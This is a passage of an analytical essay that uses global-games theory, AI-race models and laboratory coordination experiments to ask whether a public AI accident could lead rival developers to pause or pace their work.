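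For AI developers, the regime could be the race itself, and an attack would be an attempt at restraint. If the race continues after an accident, that is public evidence of what developers privately thought.

The game with private tests shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose there is no temptation, the tests have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.5. A developer whose own test reads 0.55 holds back. If it then sees its rival racing, it infers that the rival's test read below 0.5, and its estimate of the danger falls to about 0.48, below the cutoff. If it instead sees the rival hold back, its estimate rises to about 0.59. The first response to an accident can therefore entrench either racing or restraint, even if nobody learns anything more about the technology.

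Repeating the game also restores multiple equilibria under information conditions that would produce only one in a single round. The working-paper version, *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* (2004), attributes this to the combination of new information and the knowledge that the regime survived earlier attacks. Periods when no attack can happen may alternate with periods when a large one can, even though the regime's underlying strength never changes. That strength may predict whether the regime eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

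A second accident soon after the first might achieve little, because developers have just seen each other carry on. If it came two years later, after each developer had run new tests, it might stop them. So if a first accident doesn't produce restraint, that is only weak evidence that later ones will fail too.

Once developers have paused, the pause is the "regime" in the global game, and returning to racing is an attack on it. If the pause survives a scare about cheating, everyone has more reason to trust it. But a long quiet period does not show that the pause is secure, because private doubts can build up until many developers could defect at once.

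The analogy is loose because the model has many small players, while AI developers are few and can watch each other's moves directly. *Supplement to “Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change”* extends the analysis to players who receive signals about the size of past attacks, and to shocks that everyone observes. Those versions are closer to the situation after a second accident.

### The fear of being left alone

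Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games With Exit*, studies how small private doubts affect cooperation that lasts until somebody leaves. The doubts make players second-guess each other, so cooperation is harder to sustain. They narrow the range of equilibria but, unlike in the one-shot game, don't reduce it to one. Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on what players get when they fail to coordinate.

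A simple adaptation of the developers' table shows why. Let them play it every month, and let any racing end restraint for good. F is the value a developer puts on the restraint it expects in later months, measured in the same units as θ. If the danger is common knowledge, continued restraint can be an equilibrium whenever

θ + F ≥ b.

With small private doubts, restraint has to pay against a fifty-fifty rival, as in the one-shot game, which requires

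θ ≥ (1 + b − F) / 2.

At a danger level of 0.3 and a temptation of 0.4, the first condition needs an F of only 0.1, while the second needs 0.8. The 1 in the second formula is the loss from being left behind, which the first formula leaves out because developers who are sure that the others will show restraint never expect to suffer it.

An accident that raised the estimated danger level from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the F required under private doubt from 0.8 to 0.2. If the estimate drifted back to 0.3 during a period without accidents, the required F would return to 0.8, and the pause could collapse even without a new dispute between the developers.

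F also depends on how long developers expect the pause to last, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. A fixed end date is a particular problem because, at a danger level of 0.3, both would race in the last month, when there is no later restraint to protect. Knowing this, they would also race in the month before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier month.

### How far rivals race when each can see the other stop

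*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop for good. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur only while at least one firm continues, and the risk depends on the level of the more advanced technology. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings.

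If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. The limit is the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival would make no more progress, which is the most optimistic belief it could hold about pulling ahead. Such a firm stops when the proportional rise in profit from a little more progress no longer exceeds the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes. Once both firms reach that point, neither goes further, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

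The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level, and the hazard at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t). The hazard reaches 0.8 at t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. A monopolist would stop at about 1.9, so competition can carry the technology almost twice as far, but no further.

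This result is encouraging because the firms need no treaty or penalty and only have to observe each other clearly. But it depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is irreversible. Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption by pointing to the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. A laboratory that paused training after an accident could probably restart much sooner than a firm that had to rebuild, so its rival would have less reason to trust the pause.

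### When a stop is seen late

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival continues. It also remains exposed to the disaster, because its rival is still advancing the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard λ of 1 and a discount rate r of 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β of 0.25. For each unit of current profit, both stopping at once is worth 10 to each firm, while both racing forever is worth only 1.18. But a firm that stops alone, with a rival that never finds out, gets 0.74. Racing forever is self-enforcing if the average delay in noticing a stop is longer than

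(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 15

units of time.

With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would still rather stop second. After one firm stops, the other gains a little ground until it learns that its rival has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. A shorter delay reduces the gain from holding out but not the harm from racing on together. When detection is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the ceiling is therefore at most roughly proportional to the delay.

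Restraint is possible with slower news when the technology is more dangerous. In this example, doubling the hazard to 2 would raise the longest average delay that still allows restraint from 15 to 35.

### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival not being that type.

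Firms can reach restraint by stopping together at a moment both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The example above shows how much trust each approach requires when the average delay is 2. If a firm stops and its rival never does, the firm's payoff falls by 0.44, from 1.18 to 0.74.

If the firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Against a willing rival, waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45, compared with 10 for stopping on time. Stopping on time therefore gains 4.55 over waiting if the rival is willing and loses 0.44 if it is not, so it is worthwhile when trust, the probability that the rival is willing, is at least 8.7%. Stopping first gains only 2.07 against a willing rival, because news of the stop takes time to reach the rival, so it requires trust of at least 17%.

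Below the first threshold, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which both race forever. Above the second, racing with certainty is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster detection raises the gain from stopping first, because a willing rival responds sooner, but lowers the gain from stopping on time rather than waiting for confirmation. If the average delay falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain from stopping first rises from 2.07 to 5.09, while the gain from stopping on time falls from 4.55 to 1.92. The table gives the zones for several delays, calculated from the paper's formulas.

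| Average delay | Only racing if trust is below | Either outcome if trust is between | Certain racing ruled out if trust is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 7.3% and 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 8.7% and 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | No middle zone | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | No middle zone | 7.9% |

Two firms that each put the other's willingness to stop at 8.3% could stop together if the average monitoring delay were 3.3. If better monitoring cut the delay to 2 or 1, both would race in every equilibrium. One of them would find it worthwhile to stop first only if the delay fell below about 0.56.

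Even then, with a delay of 0.5, the paper's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is as high as 90%. The bound falls quickly as trust rises, to about 4% at a trust of 50% and a delay of 2. The thresholds are low because mutual stopping is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example, and they are not estimates of how much trust AI developers need.

A public accident could be most useful in the middle zone, where neither developer would stop first but both might stop together, with the accident as the focal point. But if neither stops, trust falls. Suppose trust is 13%, the delay is 2, and each developer thought there was an even chance that a willing rival would stop after the accident. If enough time passes without news of a stop, trust falls to about 7%. That is in the lowest zone, where the race is harder to end than it was before the accident.

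### Pausing with the option to restart

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what AI developers mean by a pause. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Firms can therefore avoid the risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

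Take the simple case in which the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. With α and β defined as before, the two firms face three ranges:

| Hazard | Which of the two patterns is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In the lowest range, a firm does better by racing forever than under mutual pacing, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, both firms prefer mutual pacing, but neither gains from slowing down against a rival that always races. In the highest range, a firm with a lead gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the time without risk is worth more to it than the part of its lead that it loses.

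In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1, the discount rate r to 3 and g to 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard equivalent to 0.9, mutual pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit, and mutual racing is worth 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival races, then resumes racing when the rival draws level, it gets 0.340. That is 0.005 less than it gets from mutual racing, which is enough to keep both firms racing in one equilibrium, although each would gain about ten times that amount if both paced.

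Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms that pace give up less growth. Faster safety research also makes racing less risky, but this effect is weaker under the paper's assumptions.

If capability is already ahead of safety research, pacing has to start with a complete halt while safety catches up. Halting has a cost, and the risk continues until the halt ends. With a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two firms level in the race would accept a halt of up to 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if a unit is a year. If safety research needed longer to catch up, both would keep racing, even in the equilibrium that favours pacing.

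### How long a developer can hide its progress

Another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model adds a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival cannot see the capability until it is deployed. A firm can then break an agreement to pace and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices.

Continue with the same values and a hazard of 0.9. Suppose the rival responds to discovery by racing forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. The cheating firm then gets

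B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term is its profit before discovery, and the second is its profit in the race that follows. Each takes account of discounting and the chance of disaster. If discovery were immediate, cheating would bring 1/2.9, or 0.345. If it never came, cheating would bring 1/2.4, or 0.417. Honest pacing brings 0.4, so firms can sustain it as long as B(L) is no higher than that:

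e^(−2.4L) ≥ 0.232, and therefore L ≤ 0.61.

If one unit of time is a year, the two firms can sustain pacing only if each sees the other's progress within about 32 weeks. The table shows both calculations for other hazards.

| Hazard | Equilibria without a lag | Longest acceptable halt | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
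| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 6 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 1.5 | Pacing only | 12 weeks | No limit |

These durations depend heavily on the inputs. A discount rate of 3 a year makes a payoff next year worth only 5% as much as one today. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the rate to 2 would lengthen the acceptable halt to about ten weeks and the acceptable lag to about a year. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. Just above the lower cutoff, pacing is possible in principle, but only if halts and periods of secrecy are short.

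More transparency always helps in this model because a firm is looking for secret racing, and early discovery reduces the reward for cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could do harm because a firm is waiting for news that its rival has stopped, and fast news makes waiting more attractive. This suggests that developers should monitor each other's continuing work closely, for example through embedded evaluators or disclosure of computing power, and also agree on a common stopping time so that none of them waits for another to stop first.

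The grim trigger is a fragile way to enforce restraint. In the model, a firm eventually sees its rival's true capability, so it never punishes by mistake. Real developers might misread a large training run or a delayed release as cheating, and a permanent return to racing would then be a very serious error.

### What a survivable accident would change

In both papers, firms know the hazard from the start and a disaster ends the game, so neither model includes an accident that firms survive and learn from. This extension adds such an accident. It raises both developers' estimates of the hazard, and each developer knows that it has raised both. With the values above, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

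If the estimate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, both developers agree that the technology is twice as dangerous as they thought but keep racing.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 makes pacing possible, but racing remains an equilibrium too. The accident then has to change what each developer expects the other to do, as in the one-shot game with public signals. Even if it does, the pause is fragile, because it can withstand only a two-week halt and a five-week lag.

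From 0.6 to 0.9, the equilibria stay the same, but restraint becomes much sturdier. A second accident might matter most here. It could save a pause that was about to fail because safety research was taking a month to catch up, or because each side could hide its progress for half a year.

At a hazard of 1.5, a developer with a lead would slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing, so its restraint doesn't depend on trusting the rival to slow down too. But a developer that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the rival would keep advancing the frontier. When firms can hide their progress, Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard, in the basic sense used for the one-shot game.

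In *Racing to Ruin*, an accident would lower the ceiling. If it revealed that the hazard in the first example started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would fall from about 3.5 to 1.7. Two firms at a technology level of 2.5 would then be above it, and both would stop immediately if each could see the other.

A period without accidents is evidence about the danger of racing only if developers were racing at the time. Suppose that after an accident they think racing causes an average of either 0.4 or 1.5 accidents a year, with equal probability. If they race for a year without another accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 25%, and they have good reason to worry less. If they spend the year pacing, they learn nothing about the rate, because pacing avoids the risk in either case. Investors or politicians might still take the quiet year as proof that pacing was unnecessary.

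Developers who expect a survivable accident as a warning before any disaster may also feel safer racing until it happens. That would be a mistake if the first serious accident were itself the disaster.

### Why some models find that danger does not deter

Other models of AI races differ on whether a greater shared danger leads to restraint, mainly because they make different assumptions about a player that holds back while its rival races.

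In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, the country that develops AGI first gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses c. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the increase is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, but mutual caution is an equilibrium if c is 3.

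If a rival is already accelerating, however, the shared cost c applies whatever the other side does, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. Common knowledge of the risks could therefore make caution possible but not guarantee it, and Abraham and colleagues also call for ways to verify commitments.

In a repeated version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Cooperation is easier to sustain if cautious development brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If developers thought AGI was a year away, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter them from defecting, and an accident would have to come earlier to have much effect.

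Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because a state that pauses in their model can still win, and would do so safely. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give the pausing state an 18% chance of beating a racing rival. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth the likely loss of the race.

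Mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium when a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. More uncertainty about who would win lowers both thresholds. Doubling the paper's uncertainty parameter reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2. The second threshold depends on a state that pauses alone keeping a real chance of winning, which seems doubtful if it halts completely for more than a few months. The game is played only once, but Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a version that unfolds over time, a pause would last until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

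Tan finds that the risk of ruin does not deter deployment at all, because shared ruin cancels out in the model. Deploying has an investment cost I, the system is safe with probability π, and the loser gets nothing. A player deploys once the prize is worth I/π, however large the loss from ruin, D. If I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10, players deploy when the prize reaches 2, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 12. An accident that doubled their estimate of D would raise this break-even prize to 22, but players would still deploy at 2.

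An accident could even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to deploy first, and this reason gets stronger as D increases. With the same figures, but a 45% chance that the rival's system is safe, the deployment threshold falls from 1 before the accident to 0 after it.

Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway is most plausible near the end of a race, when both players have a system ready. It fits less well just after an accident during development, when neither has a finished system and each can see whether the other has stopped. Tan draws a similar distinction about verification. Reliable evidence that the laggard is far from deployment lets the leader slow down, but evidence that the leader is close may push the laggard to deploy an unsafe system.

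Even in these models, an accident can produce restraint by changing payoffs directly. Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to lead to private liability or sharing of the prize. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that reduces the advantage of being first. If a backlash cut A from 10 to 6 in the example above, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2 to 1. With a shared cost of 1.5, that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, even if neither country thought the technology was more dangerous than before.

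## What laboratory experiments show about public signals

In the models above, developers work out what their rivals will do, what their rivals expect of them, and so on. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people reason like this by having students and online volunteers play similar games, usually for money. Most of the games offer a safe option and a risky one that pays better if enough others choose it too. The risky option corresponds to restraint and the safe one to racing, although some experimenters call the risky option an attack because they had currency crises in mind.

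### Exact public information against noisy private signals

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups in which everyone had the same precise information with groups in which each player had a noisy signal. The working-paper version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 people, with 345 students from Frankfurt and Barcelona. Players chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option that paid Y points if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer players had to join. In most sessions, the risky option needed ten players to succeed when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

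In 13 sessions, every player saw Y. In the other 12, each player saw a private number within 10 points of Y. The table gives the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded, for first-time players in the most common version of the game.

| Safe payment | Lowest Y at which joining could pay | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed when all saw Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
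| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

When everybody saw Y, any threshold between the safe payment and 76 was possible in theory, but groups quickly settled on one. Thresholds varied no more from session to session than they did with private signals, so public information did not produce the unpredictability that theory allows.

Public information made joint action more common, but only slightly. Across all sessions, it lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points on a scale of 80, so the risky option succeeded in about 3% more situations. Even this may overstate the effect of publicity, because players who saw Y also had more accurate information than those who saw a private number.

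A group's own history mattered more when the safe payment changed. Each group played half the session with a safe payment of 20 and half with 50. When the payment was 20, groups that had started with 50 had thresholds about five points lower than groups that had started with 20. One explanation Heinemann and colleagues offer is that these players had already seen their group coordinate in an easier situation and trusted it more. If so, developers that had kept a small agreement might likewise be readier to attempt a larger one after an accident.

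### Learning to race

There are few rival AI laboratories, so experiments with pairs resemble their situation more closely, in some ways, than experiments with larger groups. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, had 176 students play 50 rounds with changing partners. Some students knew the exact payoffs, while others received one of five noisy signals about them.

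The two games translate directly into the developers' payoff table. In the first, the temptation b is 0 and the danger level θ never exceeds 0.375. In the second, b is 0.6 and θ lies between 0.55 and 0.75. These danger levels are below the private-signal cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.8, respectively, so theory predicts that players with private signals will always race. At the highest danger level in each game, a player had to be 62.5% sure of the partner's restraint to risk restraint too, but only 40% as much money was at stake in the second game.

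The next table shows how often players chose restraint across all 50 rounds when they saw the most alarming signal or knew the danger was at its highest.

| Game | Private signals | Danger level known to both |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 33% | 62% |
| b = 0.6 | 73% | 71% |

Common knowledge of the danger nearly doubled restraint in the first game but made no difference in the second. In the first five rounds, though, Cabrales and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private information in either game. Players with private signals in the first game then learned to race, and reached the predicted outcome after about 30 rounds. By the end, only about 12% of those with the most alarming signal still held back.

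In the second game, the eight groups with private signals reached different outcomes. Four ended up racing and two showing restraint, while restraint stayed at around 60% to 66% in the other two.

Players' written comments gave no indication that they had ruled out plans step by step, as the theory assumes players do. They seem to have given up on restraint after trying it alone and earning nothing. AI developers will not have 30 similar accidents to learn from, so their response to the first could look more like the early rounds. In those rounds, players with alarming signals showed more restraint than theory predicts, but not because the signals were public.

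### More accurate private signals

In theory, more accurate private tests do not solve the developers' problem. But Szkup and Trevino found in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* that people do not behave as the theory predicts.

In the experiment, 202 students at New York University played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The risky option cost 18 tokens and returned the value of an unknown state if both players chose it. A player who chose it alone usually lost the 18 tokens. Players knew that the state averaged 50, and each received a private signal of its actual value. The best threshold for the pair, meaning the lowest state at which both should choose the risky option, was therefore 18. A player who thought the partner equally likely to choose either option would require a state of at least 36.

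| Standard deviation of the signal noise | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when players also stated their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

Pairs with the most accurate signals took the risk more readily and came closer to the outcome that was best for both, although theory predicted that more accurate signals would make players more cautious in this game and push the threshold up towards 36. These pairs earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with a predicted 23.6.

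Players' stated beliefs suggest why. They estimated the state fairly well, but they were too optimistic about their partners when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. Apparently, being uncertain about the state also made them uncertain about their partners.

If developers think in the same way, good private tests could support restraint even without a public accident. The clarity of an accident would also matter, because a developer that could not tell what had gone wrong might become more pessimistic about its rivals as well as about the technology.

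The fixed pairs do not explain the result, because Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when players with accurate signals changed partners every round. A more serious limitation is that the students knew how accurate their partners' signals were and that their partners faced the same payoffs, while AI developers have to guess both.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

The experiments above varied what players knew about the payoffs. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker instead varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. Their four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. They imagined being a baker who could work alone for a sure profit or make hot dog buns, which paid better only if a butcher made hot dogs.

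Everyone learned that the price made cooperation worthwhile. Some learned it privately, some also received a message about what the butcher knew, and some heard it over a loudspeaker that the butcher could hear too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives these approximate results:

| What the baker knew | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| The price only | 10% |
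| The price, and something about what the butcher knew | Just under 50% |
| The price, by public announcement | 90% |

This is the strongest laboratory support for the idea that an accident could produce restraint because it is public. The price was the same in every condition, so the announcement changed only what each person could expect of the other. But the result in the middle row differs from what theory predicts. In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, a few confirmed messages are no better than none, whereas here partial knowledge was enough for almost half the participants.

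The baker and butcher also had an easier problem than AI developers. Neither gained by failing to cooperate when the other cooperated. They learned exactly what cooperation was worth from an unambiguous announcement, whereas developers could rarely learn this from an accident report.

The difference between shared and common knowledge may also be harder to spot when nobody points it out. In the main experiment of *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, 680 online participants played in pairs as colleagues who arrived at work ten minutes apart. Each knew only their own arrival time. They did best by meeting in the canteen if both arrived before 9:00, but anyone arriving at 9:00 or later had to go to the office. If they went to different places, both received a large penalty.

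Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough for coffee. But if the colleague arrived at 8:50, the colleague can't rule out that the first person arrived at 9:00, and may go to the office. The same doubt then arises at 8:30, 8:20 and every earlier time. Always going to the office is the only plan that rules out a mismatch if both follow it.

Almost nobody played that way. Players who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident about the canteen, and choices switched to the office at arrival times of around 8:50. Players started with $10 and could have kept $9.80 by always choosing the office with full confidence. On average they kept $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. Another 122 students in Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds without real money, kept about a quarter of their starting balance.

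The researchers conclude that players either could not tell shared knowledge from common knowledge or assumed that their partners could not. They note that earlier experiments had explained the difference to participants. Developers would have to work it out for themselves, so they might attempt restraint after a few private confirmations, contrary to Rubinstein's prediction. But a developer that did so could find itself restraining alone if its rival wanted one more confirmation.

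An openly witnessed accident could avoid some of these mistakes. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants stories in which two people learned of the same event. In one version, two neighbours were together when they saw a car crash in front of them. In others, one neighbour learned of the crash privately, or each secretly found out that the other knew.

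When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were on average 88% confident that both knew about it. They were somewhat less confident about longer chains of the kind "she knows that he knows", at 76% for two levels, 74% for four and 73% for six. When asked indirectly about a chain too long to follow, 63% thought it was justified. When only one neighbour knew what the other had seen, 23% wrongly thought so.

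People therefore seem to infer common knowledge from recognising that an event is public, rather than building it one step at a time. This makes it more plausible that an accident could be public in the sense the theory requires. But the participants judged fictional characters and risked nothing themselves, so the study cannot show whether they would have staked money, let alone a company, on what the other person knew.

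### How much extra weight publicity carries

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, directly measured the extra influence of a public signal. In their experiment, 288 participants, mainly students in Strasbourg, played a two-person version of the number-choosing game that Morris and Shin used in the dispute over whether public information does harm. In the main treatments, each player received a private signal and an equally accurate public one. The coordination motive r is again the weight on matching the partner.

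The observed weights below come from the first 12 sessions. Where the researchers split a treatment into halves, the table uses the second half, when players had some experience.

| Coordination motive r | Predicted weight on the public signal | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1, as the limit when r rises towards 1 | 0.77 |

Players who cared only about the true number treated the signals equally, as they should have. When they also wanted to match their partners, they gave the public signal more weight, but less than predicted. At r = 0.5, theory predicts an extra weight of 0.17, but players added only about 0.06. They did not move closer to the prediction with practice.

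Cornand and Heinemann suggest that people stop after about two steps of reasoning. At r = 0.5, the first step gives the public signal a weight of 0.5, the second gives it 0.625, and further steps lead to 0.67. Players also underestimated how much they could learn about their partners' beliefs from the public signal.

Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people rely too heavily on private information when playing with someone else, but not when making a similar decision alone. The same tendency might lead an AI lab's managers to trust their own test results too much after an accident and think too little about what rivals had learned from the public evidence.

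A public signal can influence people even when it is meaningless. In *The Power of Sunspots* (2019), Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer asked pairs to choose numbers between 0 and 100 and paid them more the closer together their choices were. Without a signal, pairs tended to settle on 50. When both saw the same randomly drawn 0 or 100, they tended to choose that number. Highly correlated private signals also affected choices, though in theory they should not have. Cornand and Heinemann describe the experiment as convincing evidence that adding irrelevant private signals leaves players worse off.

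This supports the idea of an agreed trigger, since people can coordinate on an event that carries no information about payoffs. But those players had no reason to prefer one number to another. Developers that are already racing have financial reasons to continue and are used to racing, so a meaningless cue would probably affect them much less.

An experiment by Andreas Ziegler of the University of Amsterdam found that the effect of public messages also depends on the type of game. As theory predicts, they were most persuasive when the receivers' choices were strategic complements, meaning that each receiver had more reason to act if the others did. When each receiver wanted to do the opposite of the others, public and private messages were equally persuasive, which theory does not predict. The advantage of a public accident would therefore depend on whether the temptation to race is low enough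 that one developer's restraint encourages another's.

### When everyone shares the disaster

None of these experiments includes a catastrophe that harms people whether or not they caused it, but some climate change researchers have designed games that do. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group failed to reach €120, everyone in it risked losing whatever they had kept.

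| Chance of losing everything after failure | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded more often when the danger was greater, but half still failed when missing the target made disaster almost certain. At that level of risk, a player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, while players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. Many of the groups that failed had contributed a great deal and fallen just short, so their members lost what they had paid and still risked losing the rest.

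Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people do not know exactly how much they have to contribute to prevent a loss. They put 400 students in groups of ten and let them exchange proposals and pledges before deciding how many poker chips to contribute. In the basic game, a group had to contribute 150 of its 200 chips to prevent a loss of €15 per person. Other groups faced an uncertain loss between €10 and €20, an uncertain threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

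Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the disaster's size made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was unknown. Players often supported a collective target but then contributed too little to meet it.

The payoffs explain the difference. Half of each player's chips were cheap, and the rest cost €1 each. Every contributed chip also returned five cents to each member of the group. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have contributed 145, a player who adds five €1 chips pays €5 to avoid losing €15. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the others contribute enough.

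If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs the player who contributes it €1 and is worth 20 cents to that player, 15 from the lower risk and five returned. The whole group gains €2, but no individual gains by paying, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

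An accident could change this calculation by showing that disaster would be worse than people thought, or by showing more precisely where it begins. If the threshold remained as uncertain as before, the loss would have to rise from €15 to €95 before a player gained by contributing another expensive chip. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to about 16 would have the same effect if the loss stayed at €15. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply around this dividing line.

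News about how severe a disaster would be may therefore encourage less restraint than news about where the threshold for disaster lies. An accident that killed many people through an obscure chain of errors could convince every developer that disaster was possible, yet leave them all unsure how much restraint would prevent it. A less harmful accident might encourage more restraint if it showed that a certain kind of safeguard fails once systems reach a particular level of capability. Developers would then know what level to stay below and could tell whether their rivals had exceeded it.

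The 2012 experiment is inconclusive for AI. It made the size of the loss uncertain without changing its average, so it did not test how people respond to learning that disaster would be much worse. An AI catastrophe might also be so severe that even a small reduction in its probability would justify a large sacrifice. On the other hand, developers face something like a prize for whoever contributes least, which the students did not, and this makes restraint harder even when developers know where the danger begins.

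### Simulated races and learning algorithms

Games that imitate an AI race are more realistic than experiments in which people choose numbers or poker chips, but they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies. The paper's conclusions come from a structured discussion among three facilitators, who looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

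Races usually developed between the companies, which emphasised safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, for example through nationalisation or a public–private partnership. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most frequent moves.

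The facilitators also found that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. That fits the idea that an accident might end a race, but the account does not compare similar games with and without an accident, or separate public crises from private ones. It is useful here mainly because it shows options missing from a choice between racing and restraint. After an accident, a company might steal a rival's work to find out whether it had really stopped, and a government might impose the restraint that the companies could not arrange themselves.

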